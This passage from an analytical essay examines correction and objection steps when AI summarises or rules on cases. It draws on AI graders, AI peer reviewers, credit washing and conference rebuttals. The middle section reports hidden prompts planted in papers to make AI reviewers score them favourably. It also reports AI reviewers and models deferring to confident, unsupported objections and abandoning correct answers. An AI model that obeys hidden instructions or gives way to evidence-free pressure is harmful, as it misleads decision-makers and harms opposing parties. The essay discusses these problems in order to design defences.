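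The same model can reach a different result when it reads a case afresh. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a chat-based exam in which GPT-5.2 graded students turn by turn as they answered. When another model read the finished transcripts of 40 exams, it gave the same grade in only 35% of them, though it came within one grade in 80%. GPT-5.2 also graded differently when it read the whole transcript afresh, so the difference came from the method, not the model. The turn-by-turn grader seems to have been too generous with the top grade because it gave students credit for answers that its own detailed follow-up questions had drawn out. A model that helps a tenant improve her request and then rules on it could make the same mistake.

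AI reviewers of scientific papers have a similar weakness. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, in which AI reviewers gave way to authors' confident replies even when the replies contained no evidence. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers performed worse after reading authors' replies, possibly because the reviewers deferred to them.

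### Text addressed to the machine

A party can also try to influence the model before it writes anything. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI tools to review them favourably. A commentary, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counts 18 such manuscripts and treats the practice as a new form of research misconduct.

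The responses were inconsistent. One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI, according to Smithsonian magazine. The magazine also reported that journals and conferences had no common rule on AI in reviewing. Wang and colleagues describe several conferences tightening their guidelines or restricting AI tools. One large conference, ICML, had banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, but citing confidentiality.

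The professor's defence is somewhat persuasive where reviewers have promised not to use AI. It fails in an arbitration or a benefits claim where the office openly uses AI to summarise the file, because the hidden text would mislead the decision-maker and harm another party.

AI reviewers remained vulnerable more than a year later. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several systems on papers with added text meant to sway them. The text strongly influenced all of the systems, though some scores changed little. One system whose scores changed little passed its reviews to a second model that never saw the added text, which may be why it did better. A correction scheme could similarly give the ruling model only the disputed sentence and the relevant passage of the source record. But the source record could also contain hidden text, so the office would still have to screen what parties file.

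Most writing tailored to a machine is harmless. The law firm Dechert advises parties using the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator to write clear headings and concise statements and to put exhibits in order, which would also help a human reader. It also suggests practising on the association's Resolution Simulator, which applies the same AI reasoning to one side's documents and produces a non-binding decision. A subcontractor could use the simulator to discover that she forgot to attach an email. She could also keep rewording the same facts until the simulated decision goes her way, and nothing in the finished document would show that she had done this.

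### False disputes about real debts

People exploited correction schemes long before AI wrote summaries. In the United States, *credit washing* means disputing accurate debts, often by claiming identity theft, so that a credit bureau removes them from the borrower's file. The removal is often temporary, but a few weeks may be enough to get a loan. Similarly, a false correction to a case summary only has to last until the decision to help the party who made it.

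A credit bureau that can't resolve a dispute within 30 to 45 days has to remove the item even if it is accurate, according to Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands*. A large volume of disputes can therefore get an item removed when a single dispute would not.

The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022) alleges that Alex Miller Credit Repair, a Texas firm, charged customers up to about $1,500 in advance to improve their credit scores. The firm allegedly sent the credit bureaus letters disputing most or all of the negative entries in a customer's file. It also allegedly filed fake identity-theft reports on a government website, without telling the customers, none of whom had been victims of identity theft. The letters rarely if ever worked, according to the complaint, and the bureaus can refuse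 a report they find to be false. A federal court later permanently barred the firm from claiming that it could improve credit scores, according to the Justice Department's *Court Imposes Restrictions on Credit Repair Company to Protect Consumers*.

Nobody knows what share of disputes is false. The bureaus receive millions of letters a year alleging errors, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Public Citizen quotes, and some arrive in batches from the same postcode with the same typing errors. An opinion piece in American Banker says over 95% of such disputes are false at some banks, but this is an unaudited estimate from someone who works with the banks. TransUnion, one of the three big bureaus, reports that after a bureau had hidden debts because of an identity-theft claim, lenders soon wrote off 31% of the accounts opened, against 6% in its comparison group. This suggests that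 many of the hidden debts were real, though it doesn't show how many, and TransUnion has an interest in making disputes look suspect.

The best academic data, which cover a stricter procedure, are more favourable. In *Financial Fraud Through the Lens of Extended Fraud Alerts*, Blascak, Cheney and colleagues (2025) followed about 50,000 Americans who placed a long-term fraud alert on their credit file between 2008 and 2013. To place the alert, they had to give details of the fraudulent accounts and submit a police report or an identity-theft report, with criminal penalties for lying. Their credit scores rose by about 11 points on average once the immediate effects of the fraud had faded. Many took out new loans, and they repaid at least as well as before. If most of them had been hiding real debts, more of the new loans would probably have gone bad.

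Blascak and colleagues didn't check individual claims, and their data predate the recent growth in credit washing. The TransUnion figure may also describe a different group of people. Still, the contrast fits the idea that requiring evidence keeps out many false claims.

Some false disputes are honest mistakes. *FTC Reviews Credit Report Dispute Process and Reaches Conclusion* reports that, in the FTC's follow-up to its study of credit files, people recognised the account on reflection in 24% of the disputes where they had said it was not theirs. They may have forgotten a shop card or not known the name of the company that bought the debt. A scheme that treated every false request as fraud would have accused them of lying.

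### Author rebuttals in peer review

Scientific conferences run something like a correction step on a large scale. Reviewers score a paper, its authors write a *rebuttal*, and the reviewers can change their scores before the decision. Authors use rebuttals to correct misreadings, but also to argue, promise improvements and supply new results.

Reviewers often leave their scores unchanged after rebuttals. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports that 13% of scores changed after rebuttals at one language-processing conference in 2018, and that the changes probably affected acceptance for only 6.6% of papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of scores rose and 1% fell in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals were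 no longer in that group afterwards.

Almost all score changes after a rebuttal are increases, because authors have no reason to contest a score that is too high. A tenant might similarly report only the errors that hurt her. Acceptance places are limited, so each paper accepted because of a rebuttal displaces another, whose authors can't reply.

It is harder to establish whether scores rise for good reasons. Kargaran and colleagues found that replies with evidence tended to go with higher scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones. But the strongest predictors were the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who started below the others were likely to raise their scores towards theirs. Perhaps the rebuttal corrected a misreading, or the reviewer didn't want to disagree with the others. The data are correlational, so they don't show which explanation is right.

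Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated what would happen if reviewers moved their scores towards each other without learning anything new. They defined a paper's quality as what its reviewers' judgments had in common, and counted the top 32% of papers as good. In the 2025 simulation, reviewers agreed more after changing their scores, but the share of good papers on the accepted list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The real rebuttals may have done better, since some of them contained new information.

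Another conference, NeurIPS, tested this more directly in 2021 by sending 882 papers to two independent committees. If discussion brought scores closer to a paper's true quality, the two committees' scores should have become more alike. But the correlation between their scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. A party's objection may therefore persuade the people handling a case to agree with each other without making their judgments more accurate.

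Correction requests are easier to check than peer-review rebuttals when they concern facts, such as whether a form contains a date, rather than judgments, such as whether a paper is original enough.

### Defences and their cost to honest parties

Requiring the tenant to point to where her form gives the date makes a false correction request harder to write and easier to refuse, but the clerk must open the page to check. Asking only for reasons could be worse than asking for nothing, because the models Kim and Khashabi tested gave up 45% of their right answers when a formal objection included full reasoning, but 16% when it included none. Requiring a pointer to the record also stops some honest people. An American Banker article says that the FTC began accepting identity-theft reports without evidence in 2017 to help victims, and that banks then saw claims of fraud and identity theft rise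 by half. Some of that increase may have come from genuine victims whom the old rule had deterred. An office can reduce this problem by letting the tenant describe the missing fact and having a clerk find the page.

One defence is to show the change to the other party. The subcontractor may know that the bank delayed nothing, and the contractor is less likely to invent the delay if he knows she will read his request. This adds another round of replies, and the credit rules show what happens if the other side can't answer in time. This defence could also silence honest people who are afraid of their opponent, such as a tenant whose landlord has threatened her. In an asylum case, nothing can be shown to the government the applicant fled, so only an official can check the change.

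**Keeping both versions.** If the adjudicator can see that "late payment" became "payment delayed by the bank", the contractor gains less from the change. Credit washing depends on the lender not seeing the old entry. Old versions also let outsiders study a scheme. The website that hosts ICLR's reviews displays only the final scores, so Kargaran and colleagues could count the changes only because they had saved the earlier ones. But keeping both versions gives the adjudicator more to read, and the adjudicator may remember the wrong one. An honest party may also worry that a list of her corrections will make her look unreliable, so the record should show which mistakes were the AI's.

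An office can have a separate person or model rule on a correction request. This deters few honest people, since they don't have to do anything extra. The evidence for it is fairly good, though indirect. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side test, the judge was the same model in a new setting, so much of the benefit may come from a fresh start rather than a different model. Even then, the models gave up 31% of their right answers. A person who checks the record costs more but has better evidence than two competing texts. An office could have a model find the relevant passage and a clerk make the decision.

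A limit on the length of correction requests could save reading time and reduce the advantage of long arguments, which persuaded models more often in Kim and Khashabi's experiment whether they were right or wrong. But when the formal objection was cut from full reasoning to a bare answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected fell from 66% to 32%, so a strict limit would also lose many good corrections. It wouldn't stop a short false correction such as "The date should be 3 November". Limits also favour people with lawyers, who know what to leave out. A limit for each correction is fairer than one for the whole reply, because a party whose summary has six errors needs more room than one whose summary has one.

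**Penalties for false statements** are the measure most likely to frighten off honest people, especially those who are unsure of a date, don't speak the language well or fear the authority. The people who wrongly disputed their own accounts would have had reason to worry. Penalties may have helped deter false fraud alerts, but filers also had to supply evidence, so Blascak and colleagues' results can't show which requirement deterred them. The law's penalties also didn't prevent the fake reports that the firm in the Texas case allegedly filed in customers' names without their knowledge. A scheme should punish only deliberate lies, say so plainly on the form, and find out who wrote the request before punishing anybody.

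I would start by asking for a pointer to the record, helping anyone who can't find the page, and having a separate person decide. Together these steps deal with most false requests about what a document says and place little burden on honest parties. They are less effective against a request like the contractor's, where the record supports part of the change and the dispute is about emphasis. In such cases, the other side's reply and the old version are more useful.

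### When an institution treats silence as agreement

Institutions can exploit a correction step too. Suppose an office emails the tenant a summary of her case and gives her five days to object. She doesn't reply, and the office records that she has confirmed it. The missing date can then count against her as if she had signed the summary.

A party's silence is weak evidence that a summary is right. In the earlier example, 90 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, and 27 of the parties with faulty summaries report it. Another 46 or so, with sound summaries, ask for self-serving changes. Of the roughly 927 parties who stay silent, 63 have a faulty summary. The chance of an error therefore falls from 9.0% before anyone sees the summaries to 6.8% among silent parties. If those who respond notice only 15% of errors, as people did when they listened to altered transcripts, the chance among silent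 parties is about 8.7%, only slightly below the original 9.0%.

People also stay silent because they have given up. Authors withdrew a quarter of the papers that ICLR reviewed in 2025, mostly after low first scores. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 256 of the withdrawn papers were in the top quarter by quality, assuming that authors decided whether to withdraw based on their scores alone. An applicant who reads a discouraging summary may likewise see no point in replying.

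Under the credit rules, by contrast, the borrower wins if the bureau doesn't resolve the dispute in time. Putting the burden of a missed deadline on a company with staff to answer letters is more reasonable than putting it on a person who may have moved house or can't read the notice, although credit washing shows that even a company can be overwhelmed by disputes.

An office that gains from silence also has a reason to send notices that are easy to miss. It can then cite the low number of objections as proof that its summaries are accurate. This is a form of sham voice in which the party doesn't get to speak at all. To prevent this, the file should show whether the party never opened the summary, opened it but didn't reply, or confirmed it. Only a party who confirmed the summary has said anything about it, and she may still have missed an error.

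Treating silence as agreement may also produce the unnecessary objections that offices complain about. Once lawyers learn that an unchallenged sentence will count against their client, they will challenge every sentence that might matter. The clerk then receives many objections to accurate summaries and has less time to find the tenant's missing date.
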